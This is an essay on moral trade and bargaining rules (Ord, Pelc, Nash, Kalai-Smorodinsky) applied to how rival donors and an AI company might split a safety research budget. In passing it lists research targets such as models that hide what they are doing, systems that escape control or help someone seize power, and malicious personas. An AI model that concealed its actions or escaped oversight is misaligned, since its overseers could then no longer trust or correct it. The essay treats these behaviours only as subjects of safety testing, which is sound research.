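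### Whether the theory fits a research budget

Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, which people are born into and can't easily leave, whereas a donor can leave a research programme by not renewing a grant. He also expected officials and voters to use *public reason*, which means justifying fundamental political decisions by reasons other citizens could reasonably accept. But *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005) exempts universities and scientific societies from this requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it applies weakly, if at all, to minor matters such as spending on national parks. So a donor who funds evaluations for suffering-focused reasons would not owe the public a justification.

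The objection is right about most research grants, but this is not a serious problem. Rawls himself says that people can often reach a working consensus out of self-interest if the institutions around them have moral support. A charity and a company can fund tests together on that basis. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as fairness*, calls a conception of justice "political in the wrong way" if it is designed as a compromise between existing interests, but a research budget designed like that may be sensible.

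Some decisions about AI are more like constitutional questions than park budgets. A law that let only one company build the most powerful models would use state power against people who had no way to opt out, and could have a lasting effect on who holds power. Rawls's demand for reasons that everyone could accept would apply to such a law.

### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls seeks agreement only among reasonable people. They propose fair terms and keep to them even when this goes against their own interests, provided others do too, and they accept that conscientious people can disagree about the deepest questions. Rawls says that someone who uses a stronger bargaining position to impose unfair terms may be rational but is unreasonable. This standard excludes a company that threatens to leave unless the examiners are lenient with its models, and an activist who would sabotage space travel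 to prevent suffering. Someone has to judge who is reasonable, and a consensus that excluded every powerful party would be easy to reach but of little use.

The standard concerns how people treat each other more than what they believe, which makes it less arbitrary than it sounds. Rawls says we can call it unreasonable to force a doctrine on others without calling the doctrine false. So someone who believes that human extinction would reduce suffering can belong to the consensus, as long as they don't try to impose that conclusion on anyone. The parties to an evaluation programme could write down the conduct they expect, such as publishing unwelcome results, and apply the same rules to everyone. They could still bargain with a party that refused these rules, but the result would be only a modus vivendi.

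It is harder to do justice to beings who can't take part in the agreement at all. Rawls says citizens have two moral powers: they can have a conception of the good, and they can understand justice and act on it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems with both powers would raise the question of whether they are persons, even if Rawls had explicitly ruled out non-human persons. But an animal, or a simple program that can feel, might suffer without having either power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls suggested that his approach could extend to how humans treat animals but didn't show how. People with suffering-focused views would have to speak for such beings within the agreement.

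### What the word "safe" can hide

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "People-Centered and AI for Good" as the shared value on which countries can cooperate despite their different institutions and interests. It also criticises countries that use export controls and technological blockades for putting their own security and interests ahead of the common good. An official who favours export controls could reply that keeping advanced chips away from a hostile army is people-centred too, so both sides could endorse the phrase without changing what they do.

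The word "safe" can cause the same problem in a research programme. Suppose the three parties agree to spend $30 million on making AI safe. The suffering-focused party wants tests for malicious personas and for threats in negotiations. The flourishing-focused party wants tests for systems that could escape control or help someone seize power. The company wants tests for the false answers and data leaks that lose it customers. If each party asks for $20 million, the proposals total $60 million, twice the budget.

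Agreement on an abstraction can still be useful. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considers agreements on phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions, but says people need agreements on particular doctrines and practices to live under them. A shared commitment to safe AI might likewise persuade rivals to set up a joint fund, but they would need more specific agreements to spend it. They could start with tests that all three want, such as one for detecting when a model hides what it is doing, and leave "safe" undefined. For the rest of the money, they would have to trade support for each other's projects or bargain over the whole budget.

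## Moral trade when no single priority suits everyone

Once the three parties in the running example have paid for the tests they all want, every project left in the table makes at least one of them worse off. If each project needs everyone's consent, they can't spend the rest of their joint fund. But a party can accept a project it dislikes in return for one it wants more, and differences in moral outlook create many chances for such trades.

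### What makes a trade moral

People usually trade because they own, need or like different things. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) argues that they can also gain from trading because they hold different moral views, and he calls this *moral trade*. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up a convenience, and in return the poor receive several hundred dollars a year. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering by making a modest donation.

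Ord calls a moral trade *pure* if both parties consider the result morally better, and *mixed* otherwise. If Victoria paid a stranger who only wanted the money, the trade would be mixed. Two charities that swap a car for a new website aren't making a moral trade, even if their values differ, because the swap depends only on their different needs. A research deal between a suffering-focused donor and a flourishing-focused donor would be pure. Most deals with a company would be mixed, since much of the company's gain would be commercial.

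In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc defines moral trade more narrowly, requiring that each party also care what the other believes and does. When a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days, Pelc counts the swap as ordinary trade because neither wants the other to change religion. Moral traders, by contrast, would each prefer that the other adopt their view. A suffering-focused donor would rather persuade a company to care about AI conflict than pay it to study the subject, and trades only because persuasion has failed or would take too long.

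### Cancelling opposed donations

Trade can help even people who disagree completely about an issue. In another of Ord's cases, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. An onlooker points out that their donations will cancel out. Both think well of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead.

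The deal can still make sense if each of them thinks their own campaign uses money twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca would then expect Christopher's $1,000 to undo only $500 of hers, so the two donations together would be worth as much to her as $500 for her side. Under the deal, Oxfam gets $2,000 instead. She should therefore accept if a dollar for Oxfam is worth more to her than a quarter (500 ÷ 2,000) of a dollar for her campaign, and the same goes for Christopher. If each thought their own campaign was ten times as effective, the threshold would rise to 45%. Even someone who thought the other side's money was completely wasted should accept if they valued a dollar for Oxfam more than half as much as a dollar for their own campaign.

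The planned donations don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could cancel $1,000 of it against Rebecca's gift and still send $9,000 to his campaign.

A charity that lobbies for slower AI development and a company that lobbies for faster development could do the same, and spend the money on evaluation tools. But if the company's lobbying budget were fifty times larger, a dollar-for-dollar swap that ended the charity's whole campaign would cut the company's budget by 2%. If a campaign's first dollars pay for the only person who presents its case to legislators, they matter much more than its last. The charity should then ask the company to give up several dollars for each of its own. Ord suggests that a market for such trades could let donors state their own exchange rate.

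One such market, a website called Repledge, almost opened in 2012. It would have matched donations to the Democrats against donations to the Republicans, sent the matched money to charities, and passed any surplus to the party that had raised more. Ord thinks it closed because of legal doubts, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on a request for advice. According to Pelc, the commission eventually approved the plan, but the founder couldn't raise the roughly $2 million needed to run it.

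### Packages, turns, lotteries and side payments

The parties in the running example aren't direct opponents on most projects, so they have more to work with than Rebecca and Christopher. Two projects that each fail on their own can succeed as a package:

| Research priority | Suffering-focused party | Flourishing-focused party | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing conflict between AI systems | +6 | +1 | −1 |
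| AI for biodefence | −2 | +6 | +2 |
| Both together | +4 | +7 | +1 |

The company accepts some limits on how its systems negotiate because it also gets biodefence work that it can sell. The suffering-focused party accepts biodefence because preventing AI conflict matters three times as much to it. The flourishing-focused party welcomes both projects. But the package is fragile because the company's net gain is only 1. If the company lost 3 from research on AI conflict instead of 1, it would refuse.

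Sometimes the parties can't do both things at once. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own moral project. They would get more done by working together, but each thinks helping with the other's project would be slightly worse than carrying on alone. If they face the same choice every week, they can take turns. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin, or one can join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity of their choice.

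If the fund can afford only one more project a year, the parties could take turns, although whoever waited until the second year would risk the others losing interest. If the fund will pay for only one more project in total, they could draw lots. Let *p* be the chance that the draw picks conflict prevention. The suffering-focused party's expected gain is 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive if *p* is above 1/4. The company's is −*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is positive if *p* is below 2/3. The flourishing-focused party gains either way. Any *p* between 1/4 and 2/3 is therefore better than the default for everyone. Even odds give expected gains of +2 for the suffering-focused party, +3.5 for the flourishing-focused party and +0.5 for the company.

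A lottery appeals to every party only before the draw. If it picks conflict prevention, the company loses 1 and has a reason to back out, so the parties need to make a binding commitment beforehand.

The parties can avoid the gamble with a side payment. The suffering-focused party could pay the company to work on AI conflict, for example by covering the researchers' salaries. If the payment were worth 2 to the company and cost the donor 3 on its own scale, the three parties would end up with +3, +1 and +1. In Ord's version of the Sunday case, side payments leave both people better off than a lottery would.

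Parties have more to gain from moral trade when they care most about different things. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but favour different gods, with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Although Annie and Bob have similar outlooks, each probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with the other. The essay also describes "hybrid goods", which satisfy two views with the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might both be happy with a blissful and wise society.

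Pelc argues that as political opinions on religion, climate and vaccines all line up with party loyalty, opponents find it harder to think of anything they don't disagree about. Something similar could happen in AI. If every research topic came to count as either "for safety" or "for acceleration", there would be few projects left that one side wanted badly and the other hardly minded.

### Did you do it?

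Ord divides the trust a moral trade needs into two kinds. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other party is doing what it promised. Victoria can't watch all of Paul's meals, and he can't see where her money goes unless she shows him receipts.

Pelc models a swap in which a Democrat and a Republican agree to give to a shared charity instead of their parties, and shows why each has a motive to cheat. Suppose each has $100, and the Democrat values a dollar given to her party at 1, to his party at −1 and to the charity at 0.4. If both give to their parties, the donations cancel and she scores 0. If both give to the charity, she scores 80. If she secretly gives to her party while he keeps his word, she scores 140, and if he is the one who cheats, she scores −60. The Republican is in the same position, so each prefers the deal to no deal but is tempted to break it.

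Ord suggests that the parties check on each other and end the arrangement if someone has cheated, which works if both expect enough future rounds to make the arrangement worth protecting. They can also put money in escrow and forfeit it if they break their word. In the example, the Democrat would gain 60 more by cheating than by being honest, so a deposit worth more than 60 to her would be enough if the Republican was certain to find out. If he had only an even chance of finding out, the deposit would have to be worth more than 120 to her.

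Trading votes is easier for legislators than for ordinary voters because, as *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) points out, legislators can see how each other voted. Before the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped people in different states swap votes. A supporter of the Green candidate Ralph Nader in a closely contested state might vote for the Democrat in exchange for a Democrat in a safe state voting for Nader. Because the ballot was secret, each had to trust the other to keep the agreement, but thousands of people still posted offers.

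A research commitment is harder to verify than a public vote but easier to verify than a secret one. A donor can read a company's papers and meet the team it has hired, but can't easily tell whether the company has put its best people on the project. A promise to refrain from some line of work is even harder to check.

The parties' ethics can also affect trust. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge actions only by their results, a person should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer. Someone with a strict rule against breaking promises is therefore a more attractive partner.

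### Would you have done it anyway?

*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat for his health anyway, Victoria's donation did nothing for animals. Ord thinks this trust is harder to secure than factual trust. A contract can't establish what would have happened without the deal, and Paul himself may not know what he would have been eating in three years. The problem gets worse as people's aims get closer, because friends would often have helped each other for nothing.

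Moral trade is harder when it involves research. Projects last for years, and in AI a plan can be out of date within months. Companies also keep their plans secret and often have several reasons for the same project. A company that offers evaluation tools as its side of a bargain should expect others to doubt that it is giving anything up, since it wanted those tools anyway.

Doubts about whether the work would have happened anyway can spoil the two-item package. The company gives up 1 for conflict prevention and expects 2 from biodefence. If there is a chance *q* that someone would have funded biodefence anyway, the deal is worth only −1 + 2(1 − *q*) to the company, which is negative once *q* exceeds one half. The flourishing-focused party scores biodefence at +6, so it might well have funded the work alone, and it has a reason not to tell the company so. The suffering-focused party can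 tolerate more doubt, because it gains as long as the chance that the conflict research would have happened anyway is below two thirds.

Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest to secure over short periods, such as a year, and between friends or people known for their honesty. Funders could also use the number of researchers in last year's budget as a baseline and pay only for researchers beyond it. But AI companies have been growing fast and might have hired the extra researchers anyway.

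Something like a moral trade between suffering-focused and flourishing-focused groups took place in 2019, and it soon raised the question of what would have happened without it. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a suffering-focused organisation that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, worked with Nick Beckstead of the funder Open Philanthropy on two sets of guidelines for writing about the far future. The foundation's *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) asks suffering-focused authors to concentrate on practical ways to reduce s-risks, cite good arguments against their own views, and make sure that no reader comes away contemplating human extinction as a goal. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) asks authors on existential risk to acknowledge that the future could contain a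 great deal of suffering even if humanity survives, and to state openly when an argument assumes that future lives will be good on average. Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord were among those who endorsed Beckstead's guidelines.

Vollmer and colleagues expected "large gains from cooperation", but they also thought many of their recommendations were worth following without it, because careful writing protects the group's reputation and helps it attract talent and funding. To that extent, the flourishing-focused side might have received the same thing without a trade. It may also have given up little, since anyone who wants a good future already has a reason to mention how it could go wrong. The exchange could still have been worthwhile, because each side's guidelines gave the other some evidence that it would reciprocate.

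### Whether people would accept such trades

Pelc tested public attitudes to moral trade during the 2024 US presidential campaign. In the first of two survey experiments, 2,244 Americans imagined that they had $100 to give to a political cause. Half considered a deal with a supporter of the opposing party, and half considered a deal with someone who disagreed with them about reproductive rights. Under the deal, both people would instead give their $100 to a charity the respondent had chosen, such as a children's hospital or an animal shelter. The deal was accepted by 86.2% of the first group and 73% of the second.

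Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. The second experiment ran in the last days before the election, included only Democrats and Republicans (2,139 in total), and replaced the chosen charity with the conservation of public parks. About 83% still accepted, including 88% of moderates and 78% of strong partisans. The figure for strong partisans is probably more useful, because they are the most likely to have a political donation to trade.

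Whether the imaginary opponent was a moderate or a strong partisan made almost no difference. Pelc suggests that two effects may have cancelled out. Stopping a committed opponent's donation achieves more, but people dislike dealing with committed opponents. Respondents may also not have thought the opponent's zeal mattered, since $100 buys the same advertising whoever gives it.

When Pelc asked the first group for their main reason to hesitate, 27% of those considering the party-political deal said they didn't trust the other person to keep their word. Only 4% said they would be betraying their beliefs. For the reproductive-rights deal, the figures were 23% and 12%.

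Respondents who first read a short explanation of vote trading in Congress became less likely to accept the deal, although Pelc had expected the explanation to make it seem more normal. The effect appeared among people who tend to judge actions by duties and rules, but not among those who judge them mainly by consequences. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* reports that legislators are keen to keep their deals secret, which suggests that they expect this reaction. Parties to a research agreement might likewise lose supporters by presenting it as political horse-trading.

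These findings come from an early draft. In a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc says that trading may itself make people more tolerant of the other side and that moral reasoning significantly predicts willingness to trade. Neither claim is well established yet, because in the draft the increase in tolerance was too small to be statistically significant and the second experiment found no link between moral reasoning and acceptance.

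The acceptance rates are encouraging, but the choices were hypothetical. Respondents could sound generous without losing money or risking being cheated by a stranger. People who would trade away an imaginary $100 might hesitate to do the same with a charity's annual budget, especially if they had to explain the decision to donors who gave to the original cause. The surveys also concerned cash, which is easy to redirect, whereas a team of specialists in AI negotiation can't simply switch to designing vaccines.

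### What a trade can do to everyone else

A trade that benefits both parties can harm others. Suppose the company agrees to study AI conflict, and in return the suffering-focused party stops opposing faster general capability. The suffering-focused party gains 3 (6 − 3) and the company gains 7 (8 − 1), but the flourishing-focused party, which is not part of the deal, loses 3 (1 − 4).

Research on voting suggests that this is a real worry. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) models a committee in which two members can exchange votes on two issues without knowing each other's preferences. Members care about the issues to different degrees, and the group's welfare is the sum of all members' gains and losses. Trades that both members expect to benefit from typically make the group worse off because they override the majority, though Jones finds exceptions. Research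 funders usually have no majority decision to override, and nobody can add up gains measured on different moral scales, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. It does show that both traders' approval of a deal is poor evidence that the deal is good for everyone.

Ord accepts that moral trades can harm outsiders, but points out that they can also benefit them. He thinks it very unlikely that the harm would outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views took part. In AI research, though, a few companies and funders might make most of the deals, and animals and digital minds can't make any. The flourishing-focused party in the example could protect itself by joining the negotiations and asking for biodefence in return, but only if it knows the negotiations are happening.

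Secrecy was a problem in the 2019 exchange as well. Open Philanthropy granted the Effective Altruism Foundation $1 million over two years, partly to encourage more emphasis on "shared objectives between different value systems". The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019), who wasn't part of the arrangement, asked the foundation whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. By his account, it replied that it couldn't share further information. In its review of the year, which linked to the guidelines, the foundation said it should have published them sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

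The prospect of a trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord gives the example of a person who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. An AI company could similarly announce a reckless project that it never intended to finish, hoping to be paid to cancel it, which is close to making a threat. Ord replies that if offers to pay made things worse overall, people would stop making them. But a donor who thinks the project is real may consider the payment a bargain, even if it encourages other companies to announce similar projects.

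### Principles and sacred values

Some people object to moral trade because it seems to put their principles up for sale. Ord replies that a person can refuse any trade that requires them to do something wrong and still accept many others. None of his examples requires anybody to lie, steal or break a promise. Both 2019 guideline documents set a similar limit, under which authors were to put honesty, or promoting the truth, ahead of cooperation whenever they couldn't have both.

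A follower of Kant might object that an action has moral worth only if a person does it for the right reason, and Paul doesn't give up meat out of concern for animals. Ord answers that the animals are still better off, and that Victoria's act of persuading him may have moral value. He also cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, so after a few years without meat, Paul might begin to care about animals.

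*Sacred values* are harder to accommodate. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, describes them as values that people treat as having infinite or transcendent meaning, and so as impossible to compare or exchange with other things. They needn't be religious, and human life and human rights are common examples. According to *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, material incentives influence people's behaviour less when such values are at stake. *What Sustains Wars* warns that offering them to devoted adversaries could backfire. Both studies concern people willing to fight and die for a cause, and few participants in a dispute about AI research are that committed. But someone who believes that nothing could make up for extreme suffering may react badly if a company offers them money to drop an objection.

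They may react differently to the two-item package, because they wouldn't be exchanging suffering for money. They would accept some risk of additional suffering from biodefence in return for a larger reduction in the risk of suffering from AI conflict, and could judge the whole package by the one standard they hold sacred. Ord suggests a related solution for a larger market, a currency that people could spend only on moral services.

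Some people would still refuse, because they think it wrong to support any project that might increase suffering, whatever they get in return. The fund could let them pay only for the conflict research, as long as they stopped objecting to biodefence. That would satisfy someone who sees a moral difference between doing something and allowing it. But their money would free other members' money for biodefence, and anyone who counted that as support would have to stay out of the deal.

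## Bargaining over a shared research programme

In the running example, every party would gain if they funded evaluation tools, conflict prevention and biodefence together. Every party would also gain, though by different amounts, if they added faster general capability. To choose between these packages, the parties need a rule for dividing the benefits of agreement, and any rule has to start from what each party would get without an agreement.

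### Why a compromise can beat a contest

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence and, with it, the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

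Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals. They would start with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on, and would keep some of every species. The ecologists might consider this outcome 60% as good as victory. Both sides would then be guaranteed 60% of the value of victory, instead of an expected 50%.

They can both gain because each has diminishing returns to control. A side that controls half the future can use that half for what it values most, so it gets more than half the value of controlling everything. Some parties might have increasing returns. Tomasik's example is an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting everything is worth half, so it would prefer that gamble to any guaranteed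 share below about 71%. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but a company could resemble one if it expected the first company to reach some level of capability to take nearly the whole market.

Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. Tomasik illustrates the possible compromises with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100 if the welfarists get *w*. If both sides think they have a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 70. But a deal that gives the welfarists 70 leaves the ecologists with 51, so the two sides fight. On this curve, two equally confident sides can agree only if each puts its chance of winning at about 62% or less.

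A small party that expects to grow has a reason to wait before settling. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow and shouldn't settle early for too little. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell, and notes that waiting can go wrong. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

### Three rules for choosing a package

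Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be the three parties' scores under the default, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ their scores under a given package. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the rule now called the *Nash bargaining solution*. For three parties, it selects the package with the largest product of gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)

Nash derived the rule for two parties from four conditions, or axioms. The outcome must be efficient, meaning that no available alternative is better for both. Changing the units in which a party measures its gains must not change the outcome. Parties in symmetrical positions must gain equally. Finally, removing options the parties would have rejected anyway must not change their choice, a condition economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

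To prove this, Nash first rescales the units, which don't matter, so that the outcome with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small chance and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1. Nash then supposes that the parties could choose from a larger, symmetrical set of outcomes, none with a sum above 2. Efficiency and symmetry would lead them to choose (1, 1). Their real options all lie inside this larger set and include (1, 1), so removing the imaginary ones can't change their choice.

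Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, reached a different rule from a different set of axioms. They dropped the condition about irrelevant alternatives and required, roughly, that a party never lose because the options have improved in its favour. Their solution gives two parties the same fraction of the most each could gain without leaving the other below its default. An exactly equal split may not exist when three parties choose from a short list. They can instead maximise the smallest fraction, where *b*ᵢ is party *i*'s best attainable score:

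the smallest of (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) / (*b*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)

The philosopher David Gauthier defended a version of this rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, his version is equivalent to Kalai and Smorodinsky's when there are two parties.

The *weighted sum* is the simplest to calculate. It selects the package with the highest *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃, where the weights set how much a point for one party counts relative to a point for another. Equal weights are also a choice, because they treat a point for the suffering-focused party as worth the same as a point for the company.

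### How the rules rank the packages

The parties could build fifteen packages from the four projects, and eight of these leave nobody worse off than the default. Among those eight, the suffering-focused party can gain at most 8, the flourishing-focused party at most 11 and the company at most 12. The table compares the two best packages.

| | Without faster capability | With faster capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
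| Suffering-focused party's gain | 6 | 3 |
| Flourishing-focused party's gain | 11 | 7 |
| Company's gain | 4 | 12 |
| Product of gains | 264 | 252 |
| Sum of gains | 21 | 22 |
| Sum, with the company's units divided by ten | 17.4 | 11.2 |
| Smallest share of best attainable gain | 0.333 | 0.375 |

The Nash rule leaves out faster capability. The unweighted sum includes it by a single point, but that margin means very little because dividing the company's units by ten reverses the result. The same rescaling divides both Nash products by ten, to 26.4 and 25.2, so their order stays the same. The equal-share rule includes faster capability because the company would otherwise get only a third of its best attainable gain.

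A party could avoid the problem of units by adding up shares instead of raw scores, with 0 as each party's default and 1 as its best outcome. Peitler (2024) defends this rule in *Rational Bargaining*. Under it, the package without faster capability wins by 2.08 to 2.01.

Rules based on shares have their own weakness, in that a losing proposal can change their choice. Suppose a new package would give the suffering-focused party 12 and the other two parties 1 each. It loses under every rule, but it raises the suffering-focused party's best attainable gain from 8 to 12. The equal-share rule then switches to leaving out faster capability, and Peitler's rule switches in the opposite direction. Only the product and raw-sum rules are unaffected. A party could therefore have a motive to propose packages that it doesn't expect anyone to accept.

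How much the choice of rule matters also depends on the options. In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) calculated how far the rules can differ for two parties whose best gains are both scaled to 1. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's differ most when Nash's gives the parties 0.5 and 1 and the other gives each of them two thirds. Maximising the sum of gains can leave one party much worse off, because it can give one party everything and the other slightly more than nothing where the other two rules would give each about half.

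### Partial funding, lotteries and money

The parties may be able to fund part of a project. Suppose they fund the other three projects in full and a fraction *t* of faster capability, and that each party's gain or loss from faster capability is proportional to *t*. The product of the parties' total gains is then (6 − 3*t*)(11 − 4*t*)(4 + 8*t*), which is largest when *t* is about 0.43. The parties gain roughly 4.7, 9.3 and 7.5, for a product of 325, well above that of either package in the table.

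The equal-share rule would instead fund about 55% of faster capability and cut biodefence to 68%, leaving each party with 62% of its best attainable gain (the company's best rises to 12.5 when projects are divisible). Most of the loss needed to equalise the shares falls on the flourishing-focused party. Maximising the sum of gains would not produce partial funding like this, because if the first unit of a project raises the total, so does the last.

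The Nash rule treats a 43% chance of fully funding faster capability as equal to funding 43% of it, because the expected gains are the same. Peitler objects to this. When an arbitrator has to give an indivisible object to one of two people, the Nash rule ranks a coin toss above giving it to either person outright. Peitler argues that a rational decision-maker can't prefer a lottery to every outcome it might lead to, because the lottery's value is only an average of theirs. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also finds the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules inconsistent with rationality in this sense.

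The coin toss could be defended as fair. Peitler accepts that people may value a public toss for its own sake and that one can break a tie, but denies that a secret toss could be better than both of its possible outcomes. This seems right for a single arbitrator. But separate organisations that only want terms they can all accept need not behave like one rational mind, and they can avoid the issue by funding part of the project.

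Money makes the division easier. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small goods such as a pen and a knife. Without money, Nash's rule maximises the product of their gains by giving Bill 12 and Jack 5. If their scores were amounts of money and they could pay each other, they would make the trades with the largest total gain, 18, and take 9 each. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows more generally that when everyone has enough of something they all value at a constant rate, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both maximise the total gain and split it equally.

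If each point in the running example were worth $1 million to the party concerned, the parties would fund all four projects and the company would pay the other two until each had gained about $7.3 million. But this approach measures how much a party cares by how much it would pay. A charity with a budget of $2 million can't offer $6 million to prevent AI conflict, however terrible it thinks the conflict would be.

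### Which compromises people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule matches people's judgement. They asked American adults to imagine a local health department choosing among three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The sum of the savings is higher for the unequal proposal (203 to 153), but their product is much higher for the equal one. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life.

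When the rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 54% chose the proposal with the largest product, 17% chose the one with the largest sum, and the rest chose the remaining proposal. Other participants also saw charts that showed either the sum as the area of bars or the product as the volume of a box. Whichever charts they saw, between 67% and 76% of their answers matched the product. Participants also preferred maximising the product to maximising the worst-off group's outcome.

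Many people seem to have struggled with the bare numbers. In scenarios where the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% chose it without a chart, not much more than the third expected from guessing. The two rules also disagree less often than the experiment might suggest. They favoured different proposals in under 1% of the scenarios that Moore and colleagues built from the values 1, 51 and 101, and in about 17% of those built from random numbers between 1 and 101.

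The participants judged outcomes for other people in shared units, such as dollars or days. They had no moral commitment of their own at stake and didn't have to compare unlike goods, such as a dollar and the prevention of torture. Moore and colleagues also didn't test Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and Steinerberger cites some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes closer to it. The findings are a good reason not to adopt the plain sum by default, but they don't help much with the table above, where the products differ by less than 5%.

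### Whether power should count

Tomasik argues that power will inevitably influence a compromise, although this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. Suppose the deep ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight. Fighting is worth 80 points to them and 20 to the welfarists. On the curve described earlier, the product of the two sides' gains over fighting is largest when the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists gain more from the agreement, 14 points to 8, but still end up with much less.

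Power affects this calculation only by changing the default. Some versions of the Nash rule also give stronger parties more weight, using each party's weight as an exponent on its gain before multiplying the gains. If the company's weight were just 5% higher than each of the others', the package with faster capability would win. If its weight were twice each of the others' and partial funding were possible, the parties would fund about 89% of faster capability instead of 43%.

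If the default already reflects what a company could do alone, giving it extra weight because nothing can happen without its engineers and computers counts the same advantage twice. With equal weights, the company still gets at least what it could get by leaving. It just doesn't get a larger share of what the parties create together, since each of the others can also prevent an agreement by refusing to sign.

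A strong company may still hold out for more, and it can usually wait longer than a charity whose grant is about to end. The moral parties might then reasonably accept unequal weights to get any agreement. They should expect to renegotiate whenever the balance of power changes, as with any modus vivendi.

### Misreported values

Nash assumed that each party knows the other's preferences perfectly. Real parties have to rely partly on what the others tell them, and all of these rules can reward lying.

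The company could sway the sum by multiplying all its scores by ten. That wouldn't change the outcome under the Nash rule, but a small lie about a single project would. If the company reports a score of −2 rather than −1 for conflict prevention, the product for the package without faster capability falls to 198 (6 × 11 × 3), while the product for the package with it falls only to 231 (3 × 7 × 11). The parties then fund faster capability, and the company's true gain rises from 4 to 12.

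The suffering-focused party could lie too. By claiming that it loses 7 from biodefence instead of 2, it could limit the programme to evaluation tools and conflict prevention, which would give it 8 rather than 6. If it and the company both lie in these ways, the Nash rule selects evaluation tools, conflict prevention and faster capability. The company gains 10 and the suffering-focused party gains 5, less than if everyone had been honest. The flourishing-focused party tells the truth, and its gain falls from 11 to 1.

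Peitler designed a procedure that discourages such exaggeration. Each party proposes a package and states how good it would be for every party, as a fraction of that party's best outcome. If the proposals differ, each party in turn considers the one with the highest total. A party can accept the package, or reject it and receive the fraction claimed for that party, in which case everyone else falls back to the default. Suppose the company claims that the package with faster capability is worth 0.6 to the suffering-focused party, when it is actually worth 0.375 (3 out of 8). The suffering-focused party would do better to reject it, and the company would gain nothing.

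This procedure leads to the package with the largest sum of shares, so parties who preferred the Nash rule would need a different procedure. It also requires the parties to know one another well enough to make accurate proposals, and somebody to guarantee the payment to a party that rejects. Research funders would find it easier to ask for evidence. A company that says it can't spare researchers for conflict prevention could show how it assigns them now, and a charity that claims biodefence would be a disaster could point to what it wrote about it before negotiations began.

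### Threats

Nash's original model also assumes that neither party can affect the other without consent, but a company that dominates an industry can easily do this. Suppose such a company lets outside researchers study its models and threatens to stop unless the moral parties fund faster capability development. Losing this access would reduce each moral party's payoff by 3, and the bad publicity would reduce the company's by 1.

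If the parties treat the threatened outcome as the new default, the gains without faster capability become 9, 14 and 5, with a product of 630. With faster capability, they become 6, 10 and 13, with a product of 780. The threat has reversed the choice. If it works, the company never has to carry it out, and its gain compared with the original default is 12 instead of 4. (A company that is already accelerating needn't threaten anyone to get a similar advantage, because the default itself is worse for the others.)

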